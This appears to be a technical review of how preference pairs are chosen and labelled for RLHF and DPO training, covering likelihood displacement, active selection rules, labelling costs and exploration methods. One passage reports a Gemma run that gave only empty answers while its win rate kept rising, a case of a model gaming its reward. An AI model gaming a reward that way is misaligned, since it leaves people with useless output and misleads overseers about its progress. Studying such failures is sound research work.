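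To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different CHES scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell. This displacement depends on how the model represents the two answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict it, so a minimal revision isn't necessarily dangerous.

The most worrying results came from safety training, where models trained to refuse unsafe requests ended up refusing fewer of them. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The model already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. Training lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5%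 to 54.8%.

Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers generally had higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO increased refusals instead of reducing them. This filtering also worked better than keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs is expensive if people have labelled them. Developers can't compute the score until they know which answer won, but before labelling they could look for prompts where the model produces both a refusal and a harmful answer.

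Likelihood displacement may explain why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revisions did poorly with DPO and well with APO-zero, which directly raises the chosen answer's probability. A variant that lowers the probability of both answers made Llama worse on the same pairs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers more evidence that the loss matters. On a test made of synonyms, standard DPO stalled while a structure-aware version converged.

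A separate reward model avoids this problem because it scores each answer and has no probability to shift to other answers. It still learns little from comparing two equally good refusals.

### Quality and everything else

Most of the conflict disappears if developers consider two questions separately: how much better one answer is, and how many other things differ.

| | Few other differences | Many other differences |
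|---|---|---|
| Small difference in quality | Two identical toothache answers, except that one opens with "Sure!". The label is close to a coin flip, and DPO may make both answers less likely. | The same explanation of how to poach an egg, as a paragraph and as a list. The label is close to a coin flip or reflects the layout. |
| Large difference in quality | Two identical drain-cleaning answers, except that one calls mixing bleach and vinegar safe and the other calls it unsafe. The label is reliable, and its cause is clear. | A long, friendly toothache answer that asks about other medicines, and a curt one that recommends a dangerous dose. The label is reliable, but any of several differences could explain it. |

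Lin and colleagues selected pairs with a large difference in quality and left the other differences as they were. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reduced the other differences while trying to keep a real difference in quality. The two approaches are compatible, and the bleach pair satisfies both. *REAL* is harder to classify because it selects texts that differ from each other. Its labels probably became more reliable because answers that differ more in wording also tend to differ more in quality.

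In the linear reward model, each label changes the weights in proportion to the feature differences between the two answers, so the other differences share the credit. Suppose the chosen answer asks about other medicines and is also longer, friendlier, better formatted and more confident, and the two answers differ by one unit on each of these five features. If all the weights start at 0, all five rise by the same amount, and the question about medicines gets only a fifth of the credit.

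With many pairs, if the longer answer wins about half the time for reasons unrelated to length, the changes to the length weight roughly cancel. But if the chosen answer is nearly always the longer one, as can happen when one model writes all the winners, the changes don't cancel, and the reward model can learn a shortcut such as rewarding length. This may be why wide gaps worked in HH-RLHF, where both answers come from one family of models, and failed when GPT-4-turbo's answers were always chosen over Llama's. Geng and colleagues also always chose the same model's answers, but their two Qwen models belong to the same family and probably write in similar styles.

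Minimal revisions can miss qualities that annotators value, because someone has to decide what to revise. GPT-4-turbo, instructed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, might make a toothache answer clearer without adding a question about other medicines. Annotators comparing the two versions could not then show that they would have valued the question. Pairs that differ in many ways make it harder to tell what annotators preferred, but they can reveal preferences that the developers hadn't thought to test.

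## How many labels selection saves

Estimates of the share of labels developers can save by choosing pairs carefully range from zero to more than 90%. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs produced better chat models than 60,000 random ones. Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 20,000 labels matched the results of 200,000. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage over random selection.

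| Study | Candidates | Pairs the rule looks for | Labeller | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | One answer from each of 30 models | A wide gap in quality | A large language model | Random pairs from the same pool |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 answers from the model in training | Disagreement within the reward model | A reward model that simulates human choices | Random pairs from the initial model, with no updates during collection |
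| Oh and colleagues | Answers from the model in training | Unpredictable prompts, then a wide gap | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Random pairs from the same pool |

### Wide gaps in a varied pool

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models answer about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The models came from 12 families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 answers. Another model, Qwen3-235B, scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average counted as the preferred one.

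Most of the rules relied on a reward model with 20 small output networks, which the researchers updated after every 64 prompts. It gave each answer an average score and a range around that average, which was wider when the 20 networks disagreed. The paper introduces two rules that use these ranges to find wide gaps:

- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each answer from within its range and keeps the answer with the highest draw. It then draws a new set of scores and keeps the answer with the lowest.
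- DeltaUCB involves no chance. It picks the pair with the widest gap that the ranges allow, which normally means the answer whose range reaches highest and the answer whose range reaches lowest.

Suppose four answers about toothache have these ranges: 2 to 4 for one that asks about other medicines, 3 to 3.4 for a good direct answer, 1.7 to 2.3 for a curt answer, and −1.5 to −0.5 for one that recommends a dangerous dose. DeltaUCB compares the answer that asks about other medicines with the dangerous one. DRTS also always includes the dangerous answer, pairing it 40% of the time with the answer that asks and 60% of the time with the good direct answer. Ordinary double Thompson sampling, an older rule that keeps the highest draw both times, compares the answer that asks with the good direct answer.

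To test each rule, the researchers trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with DPO on the pairs it selected. They also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs.

| Rule | Pairs it looks for | Average gap | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst answer | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The widest plausible gap | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
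| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely best answers | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its closest challenger | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| InfoMax | The least certain preference | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from one large and one small Qwen model | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

*The average gap is between the judge's scores for the two answers. Gains are on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, in the last column.*

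Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB both did worse than random selection. They were good at finding strong answers but then compared them with each other, so even the rejected answers averaged about 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5. Both rules come from research on systems that must show users good options while learning what they like, where every bad option shown counts against the system. A developer collecting labels has no reason to avoid showing an annotator a bad answer.

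A selection rule that works in one setting may not work in another. Double Thompson sampling was the best method in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), where the researchers updated a reward model but left the language model fixed.

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB was enough to beat DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by any of the three older uncertainty-based rules. This is hard to express as a single savings ratio because random pairs never reached the same level. The two rules also did about as well as having the judge score all 30 answers and taking the best and worst (+0.111 with DPO), although they needed scores for only two answers.

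The DPO result seems solid. DRTS and DeltaUCB gained at least about twice as much as random selection on all four prompt sets. AlpacaEval contributes a lot to the averages, but without it the average gains are still 0.083 for DRTS and 0.067 for DeltaUCB, compared with 0.036 for random selection.

The advantage was much smaller with two other training methods related to DPO. With IPO, random selection gained 0.123, DRTS 0.158 and DeltaUCB 0.126. With SimPO, the gains were 0.166, 0.181 and 0.175, in the same order. Random selection needed far more pairs to reach its gains, so DRTS and DeltaUCB still saved labels, but a developer with plenty of labels would gain little from using them.

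The evidence for reward models is weaker. When the researchers repeated the selection and training five times, DRTS gained an average of 0.277 on RewardBench 2 and DeltaUCB 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from random selection in the main experiment. Even in the main experiment, matching the full dataset collected without active selection took about 40,000 chosen pairs, a saving of a third. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a reward model benefits more from variety than from wide gaps. The results for DeltaQwen support this, since it always compares the same two models and had the best result with DPO but the worst for reward models.

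The label counts also leave out some earlier feedback. The 20 output networks sat on top of Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, so the selection rules could use what that model had learned about good answers. Developers working on a new kind of task might have no such model, and their first few thousand selections would probably be worse.

A further test shows how much DRTS depends on the pool.

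| Models in the pool | Gain with DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |

DRTS gained less with only the 15 largest models than random selection did with the full pool. Most of those models' answers were presumably good, so few pairs differed widely in quality. Ten models of very different sizes worked much better than the 15 largest.

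### One model's own answers

Oh and colleagues studied online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps writing new answers and learns from labels on them. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

The selection rule first picks the prompts on which the model's answers have the lowest average log-probability, a sign that the model could answer in many ways. Among those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin, the absolute difference between the rewards DPO assigns to the two answers. The margin is 0 for every pair at the start of training, so the second step can't rank them. Later, the margin measures how strongly the model already favours one answer, not how uncertain it is about the reward.

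The experiments covered 27 combinations of model, task and labeller, nearly all with three runs per method. Random selection had a higher average win rate than the selection rule in 17 of them, including all six in which a GPT-5 model did the labelling. When GPT-5 models provided the labels for training Qwen2.5-7B, random selection produced win rates of 53% to 58% against the starting model. The selection rule produced 49% to 52%, so its labels hardly improved the model.

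The selection rule seemed to prevent some failed runs. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model as the labeller, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection and rose by 0.1 with the selection rule. The random runs varied so much that one bad run out of three probably accounts for most of the drop. In one failed run, Gemma ended up giving only empty answers while its win rate kept rising.

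However, the selection rule didn't reliably protect accuracy. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection, and in three with the selection rule. One of those three was Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback prompts, where random selection caused no such drop.

The rule also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds compared with 9 for one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model. Oh and colleagues conclude that the rule is hard to justify as a default, but acknowledge that they tested only one rule and that much larger models might behave differently.

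### Online updating and selection

Asghari and colleagues found large savings even though their candidates also came from a single model. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and compared four methods:

- Offline RLHF labels random pairs from the initial model, then trains the reward model and finally the policy.
- Periodic RLHF does the same in stages. After every 25,600 labels, it retrains both models and uses the new policy to write the next answers.
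- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the labeller compares two of them chosen at random.
- Online RLHF with selection also draws 16 answers, but chooses the pair on which 100 small networks in the reward model disagree most about the predicted preference.

Online RLHF with selection needed fewer than 20,000 labels, compared with 200,000 for offline RLHF. This saving comes from both better pairs and training on fresh answers. An "affirmative nudge" also contributed. This is a small positive amount added to every training signal, which slightly raises the probability of both answers in a pair. Without it, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it sharply worse.

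Comparing the two online methods shows the effect of selection, because they differ mainly in how they pick two of the 16 answers. The version with selection also has a slightly larger output network, but the researchers found that enlarging the network didn't improve the other methods. They plot a curve for each method and conclude that online learning and selection both help enormously, but they give a savings ratio only for the two combined. If, for example, online updating alone needed 50,000 labels to match offline RLHF at 200,000, it would account for a factor of 4 and selection for the remaining factor of 2.5.

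The offline baseline is also weaker than common practice. Meta collected new pairs from its latest model in each round of Llama 2 training. Periodic RLHF is closer to this, but its first refresh comes after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it is still the same as offline RLHF.

A random draw could easily waste a label on two versions of the same answer, which choosing pairs by disagreement tends to avoid. One prompt in the paper asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Among the model's 16 answers, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral".

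Google DeepMind's team also predicts that one million labels with its method would match one billion labels with offline RLHF, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate w after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants estimated separately for each method. A larger b means that the win rate approaches 100% faster as labels accumulate. Setting the two curves equal shows how many offline labels would match n labels with the new method, and gives

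gain ∝ n^(b_new/b_offline − 1)

If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If b were only 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 70. The prediction also extrapolates offline RLHF to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment. The measured tenfold gain is much better evidence than the projected thousandfold gain.

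### Varied answers without a reward model

Developers can also select pairs using only the texts. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose a method, AEPO, that draws up to 128 answers to each prompt and labels two that are typical of the pool but different from each other. For two answers, its score simplifies to

score(A, B) = typicality(A) + typicality(B) − λ · similarity(A, B)

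An answer's typicality is its average embedding similarity to the other answers, and is a rough proxy for quality. The weight λ sets how much the difference between the two answers matters.

Suppose nearly all the answers about toothache are direct and have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, while the few that ask about other medicines have a similarity of 0.5 to the direct ones. Typicality is then about 0.8 for a direct answer and about 0.5 for one that asks.

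| λ | Two direct answers | One direct, one that asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 |

With a small λ, selection therefore returns to the common kind of answer, and only a λ above 1 clearly favours the pair that differs in the trait.

Jinnai and Honda trained Mistral-7B with DPO and used a reward model as the annotator. They kept the number of judged answers fixed, so methods with more judged answers per prompt used fewer prompts.

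| Method | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 57.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| Best and worst of 4, half the prompts | 58.2% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| Best and worst of 8, a quarter of the prompts | 58.0% | 64.2% | 63.0% |
| AEPO with λ = 1 | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.1% |

*Win rates against the model before DPO, judged by the reward model Eurus. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, and the other two prompt sets come from HH-RLHF.*

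AEPO's benefit is modest and depends on the task. It beat random selection of two answers by about three points on AlpacaFarm and on harmlessness, but made little difference on helpfulness. Under a second reward model, PairRM, the first two gains were 1.4 and 1.3 points, and random selection scored 1.2 points higher on helpfulness.

With λ = 0, AEPO ignores the difference between the two answers and picks the two most typical of the 128 candidates, which are likely to be similar. Its win rate on AlpacaFarm with this setting was only 55.3%, below random selection.

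The budget assumes that judging eight answers takes as much work as judging four pairs. That is reasonable for a reward model that scores answers one at a time. A person comparing answers in pairs would need at least ten comparisons to find the best and worst of eight, so AEPO's advantage over that method would probably be greater with human annotators.

### Why the results differ

Pool variety explains much of the difference between Melikidze and colleagues' results and those of Oh and colleagues. Two random answers from the 30 models differed by almost a full point on the five-point scale, and DRTS nearly tripled that gap. A single model's answers to one prompt usually vary much less, so a rule that selects pairs with large gaps has few to choose from. The test with the 15 largest models supports this explanation, because the same rule on the same prompts lost most of its benefit when the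 pool became uniform.

Variety in the candidate pool can't explain why Asghari and colleagues got good results from one model's own answers. Their rule had 120 possible pairs for every prompt and selected for disagreement about the reward. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested works partly by choosing prompts, and it scores pairs without using uncertainty about the reward. The negative result from Oh and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against that rule in small models, but weaker evidence against selection in general.

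The training method may also matter. In Asghari and colleagues' method, each label improves a reward model, which then scores many unlabelled answers for the policy to learn from, whereas DPO learns only from the labelled pairs. A label that corrects the reward model can therefore affect far more of the training than it would in DPO. The DeepMind team also tried updating the policy without a reward model but couldn't make that competitive.

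This would help explain why the best rule depends on what developers are training. In Melikidze and colleagues' pool, choosing the least certain preference was almost useless for DPO, where gap-seeking rules did far better, but it was at least as good as random selection for training a reward model. In the toothache example, comparing the answer that asks a question with the dangerous one gives DPO a clear signal, but people would choose the same answer whether they valued the question a lot or not at all. Zhao and Jun have a third goal, ordering every pair correctly, so they look for near-ties.

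The baselines also differ. Oh and colleagues compared two methods that both used fresh answers and differed only in the selection rule. The tenfold saving comes from a comparison with a baseline that had neither selection nor fresh answers. Oh and colleagues might well have reported a large saving too if they had compared their method with offline DPO, but most of it would have come from online training.

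### Simulated labellers

All of these experiments used software in place of human annotators, which probably makes near-ties look easier to judge than they are.

The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* could separate almost any two answers because its score for each quality was an average of the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gave each one. Two answers that would both have received a 5 could then get 4.93 and 4.88. This method produced no ties in a test on about 60,000 pairs, whereas 14.7% of the pairs tied when the judge had to give whole numbers. The finer scores agreed with human choices on AlpacaEval only 62.7% of the time, so many of the distinctions may mean little to people.

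Double Thompson sampling selected pairs with an average gap of 0.27 points. People would probably judge such pairs less consistently than the software did, so the rule would perform even worse. DRTS selected pairs with a gap of 2.78 points, and most annotators would presumably agree on the winner. The advantage of gap-seeking over random selection could therefore be larger with human labels than in the experiment.

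Asghari and colleagues' simulator is more realistic in one respect, because its labels on near-ties are close to coin flips. It calculates a preference probability with the Bradley–Terry model and picks the winner at random with that probability. But its errors are purely random, whereas people's can be biased. It also doesn't account for people getting tired or missing differences in long texts. If the pairs with the most disagreement are hard for people to judge, selection would save fewer labels.

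### A budget with two prices

Selection reduces the number of labels but requires more answers to choose from, so whether it saves money depends on the price of each. Let g be the cost of generating one answer and c the cost of labelling one pair. If developers draw m answers for each labelled pair, n pairs cost

total = n · (m · g + c)

Random selection needs only two answers per pair. Suppose developers can replace 60,000 random pairs with 10,000 pairs chosen from 30 answers each. Leaving aside the cost of running the selection rule, they save money if

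10,000 · (30g + c) < 60,000 · (2g + c)

which simplifies to g < 0.28c. Selection pays as long as an answer costs less than about a quarter of a label.

Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all their answers took 600 GPU-hours, or about 3,000 answers per GPU-hour. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, each answer costs $0.001. Having the AI judge score every answer took another 600 GPU-hours, so an AI label on one pair costs about $0.002. A human label might cost $1. Running the selection rule on all the prompts took 32 GPU-hours, and the table includes a proportional share of this.

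| Plan | Pairs | Answers | Total with human labels | Total with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 60,000 | 120,000 | $60,100 | $240 |
| Chosen pairs, for DPO | 10,000 | 300,000 | $10,300 | $340 |
| Chosen pairs, for a reward model | 40,000 | 1,200,000 | $41,300 | $1,340 |

Selection cuts the cost of DPO data by 83% with human labels but raises it by about 40% with AI labels, because generating 30 answers costs much more than having a model compare two. A pool of ten models would reduce the total with AI labels to about $140 if each answer still cost $0.001. But the ten-model pool that worked well included the five largest models, whose answers cost more than average.

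Savings are harder to achieve with reward models, where a reduction from 60,000 pairs to 40,000 pays for itself only if a label costs at least 54 times as much as an answer. At these prices, human labels easily meet that threshold, but AI labels fall far short of it. The human totals assume that people's labels would be as useful as the judge's, which none of these experiments tested.

The 20-fold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured also looks less serious when people do the labelling. The extra 172 seconds per cycle cost about 14 cents at $3 per GPU-hour, less than a single human label. The bigger problem is that their rule usually selected labels no more useful than random ones.

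## Reaching behaviour the policy never samples

A selection rule can only choose among answers the model has already written. Even Google DeepMind's method, which needs a tenth as many labels, picks two answers from a pool of 16. If the model asks about other medicines in one of every 100,000 answers about toothache, a pool of 16 contains such an answer for about one prompt in 6,000, and no rule can select one for the rest.

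To get labels on answers the policy seldom produces, developers need to generate them deliberately, which is called exploration. Raising the temperature is a crude way to do this because it affects every word choice. Robotics researchers have more targeted methods that reward an agent for behaving in new ways. Language model researchers mostly add a bonus for answers whose reward is uncertain but might be high.

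### Practice before the first label

An untrained robot mostly twitches on the spot, so two clips of it give an annotator little to compare. PEBBLE, a method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, has the robot practise before anyone labels anything:

1. The agent trains on a novelty reward, which is higher for states far from those it has already visited. A state is a snapshot of the robot's position and movement.
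2. Annotators compare clips from the agent's experience, and developers fit the first reward model.
3. The agent trains on the learned reward. Whenever the reward model changes, developers rescore all the stored experience, so the agent can keep learning from it.

In *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the practice took only 9,000 of a million steps. But every method compared there used it, so the results don't show how much it helps. More direct evidence comes from Mu and colleagues, who found that learning distinct skills beforehand improved results on one task.

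The novelty reward in this kind of practice is unrelated to the task, and a robot with many joints can reach a huge number of new but useless positions. The practice also ends when labelling starts, after which the agent trains on the learned reward and its behaviour can narrow again.

### Labels on behaviour the agent has abandoned

PEBBLE selects clips for labelling from a stored record of the agent's past runs. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes many labels on behaviour the agent no longer produces.

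They first tested the idea on a task where a point has to cross a square to reach a goal. A program acted as the annotator and compared eight pairs of five-step clips. Random selection and selection by disagreement both often chose clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing only recent clips led to much faster learning.

The full method, QPA, draws pairs at random from the last 10 runs on most tasks, while PEBBLE uses the last 100. QPA also takes half of the agent's training data from those recent runs and cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips.

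| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

*Average return over five runs.*

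The runs varied a lot, but QPA had the higher average on every task and budget. Some of the gain comes from the other two changes, but adding only the selection of recent clips to PEBBLE improved it considerably on three tasks. QPA also beat PEBBLE in a small test with 100 labels from two people.

Hu and colleagues support the method with a bound on how wrong the agent's estimate of its long-run reward can be:

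error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is the error in estimating long-run reward. With γ = 0.99, the reward model's error is multiplied by 100, so it makes sense to collect labels on the behaviour the policy produces most often.

However, the bound only covers how well the agent can judge its current policy. If the toothache policy gives only direct answers, a reward model that scores every direct answer correctly has ε = 0, even if it badly underrates answers that include a question about other medicines.

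Hu and colleagues also found that learning got worse when they took 20% or 50% of the pairs from the full record, which they describe as too much exploration in choosing pairs. But the full record contains only past behaviour, so this is evidence against labelling old behaviour and little evidence about labelling new behaviour. QPA also did worse when they removed the part of the agent's training that rewards varied actions, so the agent's own exploration still mattered. They suggest that two clips from a very short record are more likely to be similar and less informative, so staying close to the current policy brings back the problem of uniform candidates.

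### Several policies with different habits

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, try to get pairs that are both recent and different by training three policies at once. All three share one reward model. The first policy, called the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. Each of the others maximises

learned reward + λ · log q(i | s)

where q is a separate model that looks at a state s and guesses which policy produced it, and q(i | s) is the probability it gives to the right policy, i. A policy therefore gains by going where the others don't.

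With λ at 0.5, the value for navigation tasks, a policy gets a term of −0.05 per step if q identifies it with 90% probability, and −0.55 if that probability is one third, which is no better than chance. The more recognisable policy therefore gets half a unit more reward per step. The term applies only while the policy earns at least 90% of the anchor's learned reward, which stops policies from differing in useless ways. Driss and colleagues also switch the term off for a while after each update to the reward model, so that the policies can adapt to the new labels first.

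They tested PB² with budgets of only 4 to 20 labels on two navigation tasks.

| Task | Labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| Open square | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| Open square | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| Open square | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 |

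*Average return over five runs. Higher, or less negative, is better.*

PB² had the highest average of five methods at six of the eight budgets, but the lowest in the maze with 8 labels. Each method was run five times, and PB²'s lead over the best other method is at least twice its standard error only with 4 labels in the square and 20 in the maze. In the square, PB² did worse with 8 labels than with 6, which shows how noisy these averages are.

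A further test is more convincing and closer to the problem with uniform candidates. On simulated walking and running tasks, the simulated annotator gave random labels whenever two clips' returns were within a set percentage of each other. With perfect labels, PB² and QPA did about equally well. With random labels on pairs within 10%, PB² reached a return of about 750 on the two-legged walking task, versus about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. PB²'s three policies produced pairs that differed enough to get a correct label.

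Driss and colleagues also tried replacing the diversity term with a separate reward model for each policy, since policies that maximise different plausible rewards should in theory behave differently. The reward models were so alike that this version performed much like QPA. Selecting by disagreement relies on groups of reward models like these, which may be another reason for its mixed results.

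Training three policies takes more compute than training one, though DAPPER has a similar drawback because it retrains its policy from scratch for every ten labels. Driss and colleagues found that three or four policies worked best, because a small budget has to cover all of them.

### Returning to promising states

SENIOR combines a selection rule with an exploration bonus for robot arms. The rule first keeps the 30% of pairs in which the arm moves most, then chooses those in which its direction differs most between the two clips. This avoids clips of a motionless arm, which people can't usefully compare even though a reward model's predictions about them may be uncertain.

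The bonus for a state is based on the ratio

how common the state is in the preference data / how often the agent has visited it

with the result rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its weight starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training. If a state is four times as common in the preference data as in the agent's experience, it has a ratio of 4 and attracts the agent more than a state with a ratio of 1. In a task where the arm has to lock a door, the agent soon concentrated on the area around the lock. An agent trained with RUNE, which gives a bonus wherever reward models disagree, showed no such focus.

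The ratio's numerator is close to 0 for any state far from the preference data, so the agent gets almost no bonus the first time it reaches one. SENIOR is therefore better at returning to rare but promising behaviour than at finding behaviour nobody has compared.

Ni and colleagues tested two versions on six simulated tasks, with 250 labels on four of them and 1,000 on the other two. The version built on PEBBLE succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 53% for PEBBLE alone. The other was built on MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent learns from it. This version raised MRN's success rate from 54% to 97%. Adding only the selection rule or only the bonus also improved on MRN. Ni and colleagues tuned how fast the bonus shrinks and reported the best setting, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

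The researchers then ran the best policy from each method on a real robot arm, 20 times per task. The MRN version of SENIOR opened a door in 85% of trials and a box in 90%, compared with 55% for the best competing method on each task. A program supplied all the training labels, so these results are evidence about the resulting behaviour but not about how easily people could judge the pairs.

QPA and PEBBLE both averaged 53% here. QPA was well ahead at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but well behind at closing a window (26% against 60%). SENIOR, which selects from the whole record, did far better than either. Labelling old clips can therefore be useful, at least if they differ clearly from each other.

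The agent in *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explores by planning. It learns to predict how the world responds to its actions, simulates many courses of action, and favours those with high predicted reward or high uncertainty. It uses the same two criteria to select pairs for labelling. Over ten robot-arm tasks, the average success rate during training was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% without both the uncertainty terms and the selection rule. Removing only the bonus for uncertain rewards lowered success only slightly, to 75.5%. Removing the bonus for uncertain predictions about the world lowered it to 69.8%, and removing the selection rule lowered it to 69.3%. In robotics, much of the benefit of exploration may come from learning how the world works, which has no clear counterpart for a chatbot answering a single question.

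### Optimism in language models

Researchers have adapted a principle from reinforcement learning called optimism, in which the algorithm acts as if an output's reward were near the top of the range the evidence allows. Rewarding novelty instead would work badly for text, because most strings of words a model has never produced are nonsense.

Suppose direct answers to a toothache question have a known reward of 1, while the labels so far allow any reward from −1 to 3 for answers that ask about other medicines. With a cautious estimate of 0.5, the policy avoids asking, so annotators have no such answers to judge and can't correct the estimate if it is too low. With an optimistic estimate of 3, the policy asks, annotators judge the result, and the estimate falls if it was too high.

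The KL penalty doesn't prevent this from reaching rare behaviour. By the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, an extra reward of 1.4 raises the odds of a kind of answer from one in a million to about even.

XPO, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds optimism to DPO without a separate reward model. It looks for a reward that both fits the labels and promises a high score for the best policy. The link to DPO takes three steps:

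1. Under a reward r, the best policy's score on the KL-penalised objective is β log Z, where Z is the total that turns the formula for that policy into probabilities.
2. The same formula gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z for every answer.
3. Only differences in reward matter, so developers can set the average reward of the reference model's answers to 0. Averaging step 2 over those answers then gives β log Z = −β · average of log(π/π₀).

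The predicted score is therefore higher when the policy gives the reference model's usual answers a lower probability. XPO adds a small term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of those answers.

A drawback is that the term doesn't specify which answers should become more likely. As with likelihood displacement, the lost probability could go to a question about other medicines or to something useless.

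### When both answers come from the new policy

Optimism helps only if annotators make the comparison that would settle the uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that annotators may not make it. Their examples are bandit problems (repeated choices among a fixed set of options) with no prompts and only three possible answers.

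In the first example, one answer has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The good answer could be to ask about other medicines, and the other two could be to recommend ibuprofen and to recommend paracetamol. The reference model gives each answer a third of the time. Li and Yan analyse VPO, a method similar to XPO that draws both answers from the newest policy. VPO measures possible gains against a baseline, which in this example asks about other medicines more than half the time.

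1. With probability (2/3)² = 4/9, neither answer in the first pair asks about other medicines.
2. The label then says nothing about asking, whose reward could be anything from 0 to the maximum, r_max.
3. The optimistic estimate gives asking a reward of 0 and the better direct answer r_max, since this promises the largest gain over the baseline.
4. The new policy asks with probability at most 1 / (2 + exp(r_max/β)). With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 1 in 22,000.
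5. The next pair almost certainly contains two direct answers again, and the process returns to step 2.

The method correctly treats the comparison between direct answers and asking as uncertain, but it keeps comparing direct answers with each other. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best possible score for up to exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. That is about 11,000 rounds with the numbers above, and 243 million if r_max is 2.

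However, this failure depends on the baseline. If the baseline were uniform, as the reference model is, asking would offer the largest possible gain once labels had shown that the two direct answers were about equally good, so the same rule would then select asking.

### When one answer always loses

A natural fix is to draw one answer from the new policy and the other from the baseline. Li and Yan interpret XPO and a similar method, SELM, as doing this with the reference model as the baseline. Their second example shows how this can fail if the reference model is poor.

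Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a useless answer with a reward of 0. Two much better answers have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2, and the reference model gives each with probability 1/κ, for some large κ. If the new policy gives either of these, its answer will nearly always be compared with the useless one, and will almost always win. With r_max = 10, the best answer loses about one in 22,000 of these comparisons and the second-best about one in 3,000. Telling the two apart from these losses takes thousands of labels, whereas three votes on a direct comparison would usually be enough.

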